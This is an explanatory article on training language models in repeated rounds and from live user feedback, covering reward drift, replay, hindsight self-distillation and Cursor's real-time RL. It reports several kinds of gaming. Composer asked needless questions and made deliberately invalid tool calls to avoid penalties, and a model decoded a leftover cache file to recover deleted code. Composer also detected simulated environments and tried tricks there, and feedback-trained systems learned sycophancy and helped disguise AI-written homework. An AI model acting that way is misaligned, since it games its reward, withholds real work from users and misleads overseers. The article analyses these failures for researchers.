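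In one of their simulations, the "answers" are points in a ten-dimensional space, and quality peaks at a single target. Under standard training, the policy first approached the target and then drifted away, even though the reward model kept learning from the policy's latest answers. This drift was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. Such a model cannot correct one mistake without making another, so new labels only shift its errors to other answers. Larger reward models helped substantially, and they also did better in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues.

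The proposed remedy compares the two latest reward models. If the newer one gives an answer a lower score than its predecessor did, retraining was probably correcting an overestimate, and more correction may be due. In its simplest form:

adjusted score = new score + γ × (new score − old score)

Suppose γ is 1. Answer A's score has fallen from 5 to 4, so its adjusted score is 3. Answer B's score has risen from 3 to 3.5, so its adjusted score is 4. Training now favours B, although A still has the higher unadjusted score.

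Gauthier and colleagues tried a version of this on a language model with 1 billion parameters. On 817 questions, a judge model preferred the new method's answer 242 times and the standard method's answer 201 times, with 374 ties. The gain is small, and the reward model in the test could adjust only its final layer, which makes it the simple kind for which the theory predicts the most trouble. A variant won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties, but it needed the simulated annotator's true preferences while choosing answers, and no real team has access to those. For now, there is better evidence for using a larger reward model to fix the problem.

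### Forgetting and replay

A policy can also get worse by forgetting skills it had learned. Training changes weights that many skills depend on, and if the new data contain no poems, nothing in the training corrects changes that make the model's poetry worse. Something like this happened to *Llama 2*, which went through five versions of feedback training. Up to the third version, Meta fine-tuned each model only on the best answers written by the version before it. The third version was better overall but worse than earlier versions at writing lines that rhyme.

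From then on, Meta added top-scoring answers from all earlier versions to the training data. This technique, called replay, mixes older data into a new round so that the model keeps earlier skills. *Llama 2* reports that replay solved the problem and improved performance considerably, but gives no figures.

Zhao and colleagues at Airbnb retrained their customer-support models from the previous checkpoint and compared training on a mixture of old and new labels with training on new labels only. With the mixture, the share of relevant documents among the top eight results was 8% higher on old cases, as expected if replaying old labels prevents forgetting. It was also 4% higher on recent cases, so the old labels were still useful for new cases. The paper does not give the sizes of the two training sets, and the mixture may have done better partly because it was larger.

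Zhao and colleagues got the best results with equal amounts of old and new data for the model that writes replies, and one part old to two parts new for the model that ranks documents. These ratios are reasonable starting points for another team, but the best ratio depends on how quickly the product changes.

Replay does not preserve everything. Meta adds the general training data from Llama 3.1 to each version of its character model to protect skills such as mathematics and programming. The seventh version still scored well below the general-purpose Llama 3 model of the same size on some tests:

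| Test | General-purpose Llama 3 | Character model V7 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.1% | 92.3% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 68.0% | 50.5% |
| Short programming tasks (MBPP) | 86.0% | 66.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6% | 79.5% |

Nie and colleagues accept these losses because people rarely choose a chat character for its ability to do algebra. The losses might have been greater without replay. A team whose users need such skills should test for them in every round.

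Old data are riskier for a policy than for a reward model. A reward model can still learn from an old comparison which of two answers people prefer, but fine-tuning a policy on an old answer teaches it to write like an earlier, usually weaker version of itself. This is a good reason to reuse only the best old answers, as Meta did for *Llama 2*.

### From Llama 2 to current practice

Meta collected new comparisons for *Llama 2* every week, over 1.4 million in all. Before training each new version, it made sure to have labels on the latest model's answers. Early versions used only rejection sampling, and Meta later ran reinforcement learning on top of it. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated answers for rejection sampling, and Meta trained the smaller models on the best of them.

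*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds for the Llama 3 models. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs. For rejection sampling, it usually sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt from the previous round's best checkpoint. Annotators compared answers from two different models, and Meta gave them harder prompts as the models improved. At each stage, Meta also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings, which makes the result depend less on any single run.

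Teams now normally train models in repeated rounds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction to the field, describes production training as an ongoing process in which teams keep updating the preference data, test prompts, safety policies and reward models. Teams that describe the methods behind their recent systems agree less about where the policy should start each round. Meta restarts its character models from Llama 3.1, while Airbnb continues from the previous checkpoint and relies on replay.

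*Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) trains a model that plans how to generate and revise an image. Training runs for five rounds, each continuing from the latest checkpoint and measuring KL divergence from that checkpoint, not from the original. This arrangement did worst in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues. It may be safer here because each task has a fixed list of requirements for the image, and such a list is probably harder to exploit than a model of human taste.

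Other teams continue from recent weights but keep some connection to older ones. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) blends the current policy with earlier ones to make the reference model for each of three rounds, which penalizes the policy for drifting from its earlier versions. Meta uses a moving average of the initial and intermediate checkpoints as the reference model within a run. *RLoop* (2025) collects solutions from across a whole reinforcement learning run, consolidates them into a new policy and starts the next run from there.

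### A plan for round four of a small project

Suppose a small team runs a cooking assistant and has collected 1,000 comparisons in each of four rounds. It has split the data by user, set aside 200 comparisons from each round for testing, and had several annotators label each test pair. That leaves 3,200 comparisons for training.

The team trains a new reward model on all 3,200 pairs, starting from the same base model as in earlier rounds. It then tests this model and round three's on the 200 new test pairs. If the old model scores 58% and the new one 72%, retraining was clearly necessary. With only 200 pairs, each score has a margin of error of six or seven points, so a difference of two or three would mean little. The team also tests both models on the 600 older test pairs. If the new model does clearly worse there, the old and new labels probably conflict, and the team should check whether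 the labeling guidelines changed before going further.

To train the policy, the team returns to the original fine-tuned model and first fine-tunes it on equal parts new and old data. The new half consists of round three's best answers to recent prompts. The old half combines the best answers from earlier rounds with some of the original fine-tuning data. The new reward model should choose the best answers from every round afresh, because older reward models scored them on different scales. This way, the policy learns from earlier policies' good answers without starting from their weights. The team then runs reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest traffic.

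The team also needs to know when to stop, and the training score will not tell it. In the experiments that motivated *RLoop*, the reward on training problems rose for more than 700 steps, while accuracy on unfamiliar problems stalled or fell from about step 140. Over-optimisation also contributed to the failure of V12 of Meta's characters. The team therefore trains a second reward model on the same labels but from a different base model, never uses it for training, and checks the policy with it every 100 steps on prompts from the test users. The results might look like this:

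| Step | Score from the training reward model | Score from the second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 300 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 400 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 500 | 2.3 | 0.6 |

The team stops training when two checks in a row score below the best so far, then returns to the best checkpoint. Here it stops at step 500 and keeps the checkpoint from step 300, although the training score was still rising.

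The second reward model learned from the same annotators and shares their biases, so people make the final judgment. Annotators compare the checkpoint with round three's model on 200 fresh prompts, without knowing which is which. If the two were equally good, the checkpoint would win about 100 comparisons and could easily win 110 by chance, so the team requires at least 114 wins before starting release tests. If the checkpoint falls short, round three's model stays in service and the new labels go into round five. Before paying for another 1,000 labels, the team should try a larger reward model on the 3,200 it already has.

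## Training directly on users' follow-up messages

Labels are expensive, but users criticise a model's answers for free. Someone who asked for a yes or a no and got a whole sentence may write back, "I said YES or NO only." Unlike a thumbs-down, that message shows what was wrong with the answer.

Users often give feedback in their follow-up messages. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of messages opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, and 27% retried an earlier request with feedback on the last answer. Only 1% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback.

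### Rescoring an answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on follow-ups without annotators or a reward model. They start from the observation that a model often answers better once it has read the complaint. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers a user, and the system records the probability of each token in the answer.
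2. The user replies. The system adds the reply to the original prompt, with a note that this is a future message the model should use as guidance.
3. The model writes nothing new. It scores its old answer again, token by token, with the reply in view.
4. For each token, the system divides the new probability by the old one and takes the logarithm. Training makes tokens with a positive result more likely and tokens with a negative result less likely.

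The update changes how the model behaves without the follow-up in its prompt, so it should learn to avoid the mistake before anyone complains.

In the paper's example, a user asks for a YES or NO on whether water is wet, and the model answers "YES, water is wet." The probabilities below are made up to show how the calculation works.

| Token | Original probability | Probability with the follow-up in view | Log-ratio |
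|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |

The comma gets the largest penalty because the answer should have stopped there. "Is" and "wet" get almost no penalty because they follow naturally after the comma. A thumbs-down would have penalized the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

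This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from a version of itself that has more information. The log-ratio, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the negative KL divergence between the policy and its hindsight version, so raising that average brings the two closer together.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that, under idealised assumptions, this training maximises the user's hidden reward. The argument is weak. It leaves in a normalising term that varies between answers, so a higher log-ratio doesn't necessarily mean a higher reward. It also assumes that the model treats the follow-up as evidence about which answer came before it. Under that assumption, a complaint about wordiness would make the wordy answer more likely, because wordy answers provoke such complaints. In practice the method relies on the model following the note in the prompt, so the case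 for it has to come from experiments.

### Results on 14,000 real conversations

The main experiment used WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat conversations selected because they contain feedback. About 14,000 of these conversations included at least one follow-up, which gave around 50,000 answers to learn from. The team trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each. In the table, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard use AI judges to compare answers with a reference model's, IFEval tests whether the model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

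| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B (supervised) | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B (DPO) | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

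Most changes are small gains. Qwen3-4B improved most on AlpacaEval but got worse on the hard prompts, which cover mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret follow-ups less reliably.

The answers in these conversations came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so each model being trained was rescoring another model's answers and learning to avoid mistakes it might never have made. Correcting for this would have required the original token probabilities, which the dataset does not contain. The gains did not come from imitating GPT, since ordinary fine-tuning on the logged answers lowered Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

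### Rewriting the answer instead

Jin and colleagues, at Meta, have the model rewrite its answer after reading the user's follow-up. They pair the rewrite with the original, mark the rewrite as better, and train on these pairs with DPO. Each pair also includes a persona, a summary of the user's preferences that a model writes from their past conversations. Personas help account for differences between users. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 50% preferred expansive answers and 36% preferred concise ones.

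Many requests receive no feedback. For each of these, the model generates 64 answers, a reward model scores them with the persona as context, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair.

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and with a simpler version of each. OpenAI's o3 model then compared the trained models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones, judging how well each suited the user and which the user would prefer overall.

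| Training | Wins on personalisation | Wins overall | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites that ignore the follow-up | 52.5% | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites that use the follow-up | 54.6% | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without personas | 52.7% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with personas | 61.0% | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Rewriting without the follow-up produced 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained, so users' follow-up messages account for less than a third of the improvement. Personas helped with personalisation but made little difference on AlpacaEval, where the questions aren't tied to particular users. In a small human study, ten participants preferred the two full methods to the untrained model in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons.

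These gains depended heavily on filtering. The team discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original and applied further quality checks. With filtering, the rewrite method gained 23.4 points on the user-based tests and 17.7 on the standard ones, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 without it. Filtering may have mattered so much partly because the team kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama, so a complaint could refer to a fault that the new reply did not have. The method reduces the need for annotators but still requires a good reward model.

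### Do follow-ups add anything?

Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison and got mixed results. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, either with the user's follow-up or from the request alone. They then fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers. On WildChat data, using the follow-up raised Vicuna's score on 80 short questions from 6.38 to 6.86, but lowered its score on longer, harder requests from 28.0 to 23.4. Mistral's score on the harder requests fell from 51.7 to 31.8. The harder requests usually state explicitly what the user wants, and Liu and colleagues suspect that a model trained to infer unstated wishes gives less weight to explicit instructions.

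Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the way researchers evaluate the answers. They had models revise answers from real conversations with and without the user's follow-up, and an AI judge checked whether each revision had fixed the user's problem. The follow-up raised the share of fixed problems from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. But when only the revision that used the follow-up had fixed the problem, a judge that saw just the request and the two revisions chose it 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

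The figures from real conversations are not very reliable. The check for fixed problems agreed with human annotators only slightly better than chance (0.24, where 1 is perfect). It also measures whether a revision did what the user wanted in the follow-up, which favours revisions written with the follow-up in view. A second experiment, in which the researchers planted mistakes in good answers, is more convincing because agreement with humans was 0.81. In that experiment, feedback telling Gemini how to correct the mistake raised the share of mistakes it fixed from 86% to 96%. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the mistake, the judge chose it just 55% of the time.

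If AI judges miss real corrections, benchmarks that rely on them understate how much models can learn from follow-ups. A reward model used as a filter could have the same weakness, so the filter in Jin's method may discard some of the most useful rewrites. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, so they have not shown that the benefit carries over to trained models.

### Lessons that apply only sometimes

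A model can learn the wrong lesson from a follow-up message even when the message is sincere and accurate. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. If the model learns from this to make every pasta recipe vegan, it has applied one user's preference to everyone. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model review real feedback, it judged that only 47.9% should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

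In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to apply each lesson from user feedback only to the requests it suits. Their system splits a follow-up into separate points and checks whether a fully valid answer to the original request could leave each one out. Suppose a user asked for a pasta recipe in under 200 words, got one of 400 words, and replied, "Too long. Make it vegan. And which wine should I buy?"

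- The length is a "Fix", because every valid answer had to respect the limit.
- The vegan version is a "Spec", an optional refinement that suits some requests.
- The wine is a "Null", a separate request that says nothing about how good the recipe was.

In real conversations, Qwen3-8B labelled 19% of the points Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null. By this measure, only the points labelled Fix should change the model's default behaviour.

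The system trains two small sets of extra weights, the Generalist and the Specialist, on top of the same frozen model. The Generalist learns only from Fixes, using Kleine Buening's method with an added penalty for drifting from the original model. The Specialist learns from Specs. It reads the request and the Generalist's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or suggests a change, which the Generalist makes. It gets no follow-up while in use, so it has to judge from the request whether a refinement fits. Nulls have no effect on either set of weights.

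On MemoryBench, a test of learning from simulated feedback, this raised the average score from 49.2 to 55.9 for Qwen3-8B and from 49.8 to 53.2 for Ministral3-14B. Kleine Buening's original method, which learns from the whole message at once, reached 49.6 and 48.7, leaving Ministral slightly worse than before training. The Specialist also needs training examples in which it should leave the answer alone. When Li and colleagues removed them, Ministral's IFEval score after training on real feedback fell from 69.7 to 57.6.

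Training the full system on real feedback raised Ministral's scores by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, but its win rate against the logged answers rose by only 1.1 points on unseen requests from the same collection of real conversations. Li and colleagues suggest this may be partly because real feedback less often gives a model something clear to learn. An AI annotator found feedback that was relevant, specific and possible to act on in 97% of the simulated tasks but only 50% of the real ones.

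Another option is to tie each preference to the person who expressed it. In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) have the model write guesses about a user, such as "prefers vegan recipes", and rate its confidence in each from 1 to 5. The model revises the guesses as new evidence arrives, and both the policy and its hindsight version receive them as input during training. In tests with simulated users who gave feedback on writing style, the win rate over the untrained model ranged from 0.7 points lower to 4.4 points higher than with plain self-distillation. The gains are modest, but a written guess is easier to inspect and correct than a change in the weights.

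### When the follow-up is misleading

The most common follow-up in WildChat is a new request, which may have nothing to do with the previous answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues examined cases such as a user who asks for an email and then for 27 × 4, and found log-ratios close to zero. Some were slightly positive, so the method can treat a change of subject as mild approval, just as it may treat polite thanks as a sign of success. To test the effect on a larger scale, they trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, not selected for feedback. The AlpacaEval score rose by 1.4 points, compared with 2.6 on the selected data, and the score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Irrelevant messages therefore seem to reduce the gains from training more than they harm the model.

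*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit check, using a judge model to decide whether each reply contains a meaningful correction. If it does, the judge condenses the correction into a short hint, and the system rescores the answer given the hint. Otherwise, the system uses the reply only as a good, bad or neutral rating of the answer.

Mistaken users are harder to handle, because a wrong correction can be relevant and specific. If a user insists that 7 × 8 is 54 and the model changes its answer to 54 after reading the message, self-distillation trains it to give that answer to other users. Li's system has the same weakness, since it relies on the model to detect that no valid answer would contain the error. Methods that learn from corrections could therefore make a model more sycophantic, especially on subjects where it is less accurate.

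Some users sincerely want something harmful. Liu and colleagues found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. One of the simulated users in OpenClaw-RL is a student who wants homework that does not look AI-written, and the system learned to produce it in about 12 sessions. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt so that the model could disregard harmful feedback when it rescores the answer, but they did not test this.

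### Fixed logs and simulated users

The main results from Kleine Buening, Jin, Liu and Li all come from training on fixed logs. In a live loop, users would respond to the updated model, and their responses would shape the next update. Jin and colleagues believe a live loop would bring major gains but leave it to future work.

Most tests that update the model while it interacts with users rely on simulated users. In one by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a simulated user preferred concise, casual answers for beginners. After 50 interactions, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. When the researchers reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. This is useful if someone's tastes change, but it also means a few hundred messages can undo what a model has learned.

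Wang and colleagues measured how many sessions a model needed before its first answer suited the user three times in a row. Training on marks alone took 14.1 sessions on average, hints alone 29.7, and both together 10.3. A hint gives more information than a mark, but many replies do not contain one. The team also had to cap the log-ratios, because a few extreme values could destabilise training. If a hint cuts a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.000006, the log-ratio is −11.5, nearly four times the comma's penalty in the earlier example. Their cap limits both penalties to −1.

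*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) is an exception, because it tested repeated learning with real people over a long deployment. The model learned from the feedback implied by their replies, without annotators. But the participants all worked on one task designed for the study, and the method reduced each reply to a single reward. The experiment supports learning from real users' reactions over time, but it did not test the token-by-token training signals that newer methods extract from users' messages.

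## Updating a live model every few hours

Cursor's developers train the coding tool's models on customers' reactions and complete a full round within hours. They have done this with a model that completes code as people type and with Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor took the name Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

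### Why fresh data matter

Feedback on an old version describes that version's mistakes. Suppose 20% of the suggestions from last month's model called functions that did not exist, but only 1% of the current model's do. Many of the rejections in last month's logs would teach the current model to avoid a mistake it rarely makes. The logs would also contain no feedback on new kinds of mistakes the model has started making since.

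Reinforcement learning also needs recent answers for a mathematical reason. It works out how to change the weights by averaging over many answers, and the result is reliable only if the current policy wrote them. A team can correct for older answers using the ratio of the current policy's probabilities to the old policy's, but an exact correction multiplies the ratios for all the tokens in an answer. If the current policy is 2% more likely than the old one to write each of 200 tokens, the answer counts about 52 times as much as usual. If it is 2% less likely to write each token, the answer counts about one-fiftieth as much. A few answers then dominate the average, so the update depends heavily on which answers happen to be in the batch. Capping the ratios reduces this noise but makes the correction inexact.

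Nie and colleagues got a 10.6% gain in engagement depth by training on recent prompts instead of older ones. That is larger than the gain from five of the eight versions of Meta's characters released after launch. Both models in the test started from the same checkpoint and wrote new replies during training, so only the conversation histories differed in age. The older prompts may also have covered different topics, which could explain part of the gain.

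Data that are only minutes old do much less harm. Fireworks supplies computing infrastructure for Composer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks estimates that when training on simulated tasks, using slightly outdated attempts reduces learning by perhaps a few percent, while waiting for fresh ones would leave about half the hardware idle.

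Even fresh data can need correcting, because the machines that run the model and those that train it can compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Composer passes each token through a few of its many specialised sub-networks, and a tiny numerical difference can change which ones it uses. Cursor therefore records which sub-networks the model uses when it writes an answer and makes the training machines use the same ones, with some exceptions for implausible choices.

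### Learning when not to suggest code

Cursor's completion model, Tab, runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The programmer's next action is often impossible to predict, and wrong suggestions are distracting. GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, used a separate small model to score each situation on 11 features, and showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to withhold suggestions that were likely to be wrong.

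Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, then:

expected reward for showing = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. At 40%, the expected reward is +0.15, and at 10% it is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. A team that wanted a threshold of 40% could use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4.

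Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Without an adjustment for size, suggesting a closing bracket could receive the same reward as suggesting a whole function.

Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300. The new one would make 790, and programmers would accept about 303, so unwanted suggestions would fall from 700 to about 487 with almost no change in the number accepted. This is an improvement, though a good separate filter might have achieved much of it. Cursor also did not compare its two-hour cycle with a slower one.

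RLinf, an outside team, has tried to copy the system. Its paper, *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), describes an editor plug-in that counts a suggestion as accepted only if the user presses Tab within 10 seconds, before doing anything else. If a programmer spends 11 seconds reading a long suggestion and then accepts it, the plug-in counts it as rejected. The team did not have enough users for a real test, so an AI judge scored the completions. The score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above the 6.5 of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The experiment shows that the software works, but it does not show whether a model would learn as much from real users' acceptances.

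### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding model, reads files, edits code and runs commands. It learns most of its skills on simulated tasks, where a programmer's computer is fairly easy to simulate but the programmer is harder. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor also trains the model on interactions with real users.

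The process begins in the editor, where software turns users' actions into signals. Heule and Katz describe two that Cursor uses in A/B tests in *Continually improving our agent harness*. One is the share of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed periods. For the other, a language model reads the user's next message for signs of whether the agent's work succeeded. A request for the next feature suggests that it did, while a pasted error report suggests that it failed.

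A data pipeline then gathers billions of tokens of interactions with the current checkpoint, and Cursor converts them into rewards. Part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes, but Cursor keeps the full formula secret. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, would not describe the reward signal in his interview with Sequoia Capital.

Next, training adjusts all the model's weights. Live feedback is noisy partly because each request gets only one attempt. In a simulation, Composer can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the other four were clearly worse than the model can manage. With a real user, a single failure may mean the model did badly or the task was hard. Cursor therefore needs large batches, and much of its hardware sits idle while they accumulate.

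Before release, the new checkpoint has to pass automatic tests for serious regressions. The main one, CursorBench, consists of tasks from Cursor engineers' working sessions. A typical task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks. The tests still miss some problems, because, as Jain notes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, a result can pass an automatic grader and still feel worse to a developer.

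If the tests go well, Cursor releases the checkpoint through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user. A full copy of Composer 2 is about a terabyte, so in simulated training Cursor sends only the changes between versions, which compress to a few gigabytes. The live loop uses the same transfer system.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, live training increased the persistence of the agent's edits by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and cut response delays by 10.3%. Cursor published no margins of error or sample sizes. All three figures could also improve if Composer attempted fewer difficult edits.

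### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

At one point, Composer learned to avoid difficult edits by asking clarifying questions, because code it had not written could not lower its reward. Suppose a good edit gets a reward of 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. If an edit has a 40% chance of being good, its expected reward is −0.2, so asking a question scores higher on average even when the request is clear.

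Tab's reward has the same structure, but it is harmless for code completion. A programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing, whereas someone who asks an agent to fix a bug and gets a question instead of an edit still has the bug. Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but the reward never made further questions less attractive, so the rate of editing would have collapsed without a correction. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but has not published the new formula. One possible fix is a small negative reward for asking a question when the request was already clear.

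Composer also learned to misuse tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, presumably because it looked like a technical fault, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. With the same invented rewards, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0, so training favors an invalid call over a real attempt.

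Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call now earns −1, trying the task is again better than making a broken call. When a model can influence what a data filter removes, the filter is in effect part of the reward, so teams that filter their training data should check whether the model has that influence.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

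Jackson and colleagues argue that live training creates more opportunities for reward hacking but also makes hacks easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users notice when their work is not done. Cursor can then treat each hack as a bug report and use it to improve the system.

Cursor's own examples give this only limited support. The team caught the excess questions by tracking how often Composer edited code, which it could also have done in a simulation. The pipeline discarded the examples with broken tool calls, so the model could not learn from users' annoyance, however strong.

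Meta's version V12 is better evidence. A reward model scored V12's replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, an unusually high share, yet engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the live test. Users exposed the problem because the test measured something other than the reward the policy had trained on. In Composer's loop, the reward comes from users' reactions, so the team needs separate measures to check it.

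Developers can also find hacks without users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a program. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and decoded it to recover part of the deleted code. Cursor caught this with automated monitoring. Live training, however, removes shortcuts that exist only because a task is artificial. Cassano says that Composer sometimes detects that it is in a simulated environment and tries tricks there.

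The argument fails when users cannot see the damage. Suppose Composer hides an error message instead of fixing the fault behind it. The program seems to work, so the user keeps the edit and asks for the next feature, and both signals that Heule and Katz describe indicate success. The argument also fails when users enjoy the hack, as with flattery, or when dissatisfied users leave without complaining and no longer appear in the data. The argument is most convincing for work that users can check quickly, which includes much everyday programming.

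Even when users expose a hack, it affects them first. If a team updates its model every five hours and takes a day to notice a problem, it may release four more checkpoints with the same fault in the meantime. This is one reason to keep slower reviews alongside fast updates.

### When feedback takes hours or days

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, because most interactions are short. In AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer* (2025), Cursor's Lee Robinson contrasts quick exchanges like these with background work that might last thirty minutes, hours or days. For its later model Grok 4.7, Cursor and SpaceXAI weighted reinforcement learning towards problems that take many hours.

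If a task takes two days and Cursor releases a checkpoint every five hours, about nine newer versions will have appeared by the time the user judges the result, so the feedback is no longer on-policy. Training only on tasks that finish within one cycle would keep the data fresh, but the model would learn mostly from short tasks. The team has been shortening the cycle to make training more stable while it looks for the right settings, but Cassano expects Cursor to lengthen it again.

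Longer tasks also produce fewer judgements. If each user goes from judging ten results a day to judging one, a batch of the same size takes ten times as long to collect. Jackson and colleagues expect each judgement to be clearer, since the user will evaluate finished work instead of a single edit. But a clear judgement of the finished work does not show which of several hundred steps caused a failure.

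For Composer 2.5, Cursor addressed this by giving feedback at the step where something went wrong. If the model tries to use a tool that does not exist, gets an error and then carries on successfully, the final reward barely reflects the mistake. Cursor therefore applies something like the hindsight method of Kleine Buening and colleagues to that step alone. In place of a user's complaint, Cursor supplies its own hint, such as a list of the available tools.

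An agent can also ask for feedback before it starts work. Cursor says its long-running agents propose a plan and wait for approval, because one slightly wrong assumption at the start can ruin the whole result. Approval comes quickly enough for a fast training loop, but it is weak evidence that the finished work will be good, since the agent can carry out a sensible plan badly.

Late feedback can still be useful. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including interactions between developers and agents. An agent can also learn without a new checkpoint. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) considers agents that get one live attempt at each task and one piece of feedback on the outcome, after which the user may move on. Such an agent can update its weights, or it can save a lesson in its stored memories or skills instead.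 If a user reports after two days that the agent forgot to back up a database, a saved note could prevent the same mistake on the next task, whichever checkpoint is then in service.

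## Testing, releasing and rolling back each version

Cursor can release several checkpoints a day because automatic tests do most of the checking. A team that releases every few weeks also has time for slower checks. The table lists the usual checks in order, and the first five happen before any ordinary user sees the new version.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on held-out prompts | Lost skills and known faults, such as needless refusals | Faults that nobody wrote a test for |
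| Reward-model win rate | Whether training raised the reward on new prompts | Answers that the reward model overrates |
| Side-by-side human judgement | Which version people prefer, reply by reply | Rare faults and effects that build up over many chats |
| Hands-on expert testing | Odd habits that nobody thought to measure | How common a problem is |
| Safety tests | Dangerous answers to known kinds of request | Harm in chats that seem friendly and ordinary |
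| Small A/B test | What users do with the new version | Slow harms, rare harms and harms that users enjoy |
| Staged release to more and more users | Rarer faults and technical failures | Harms that take longer to appear than the stages last |

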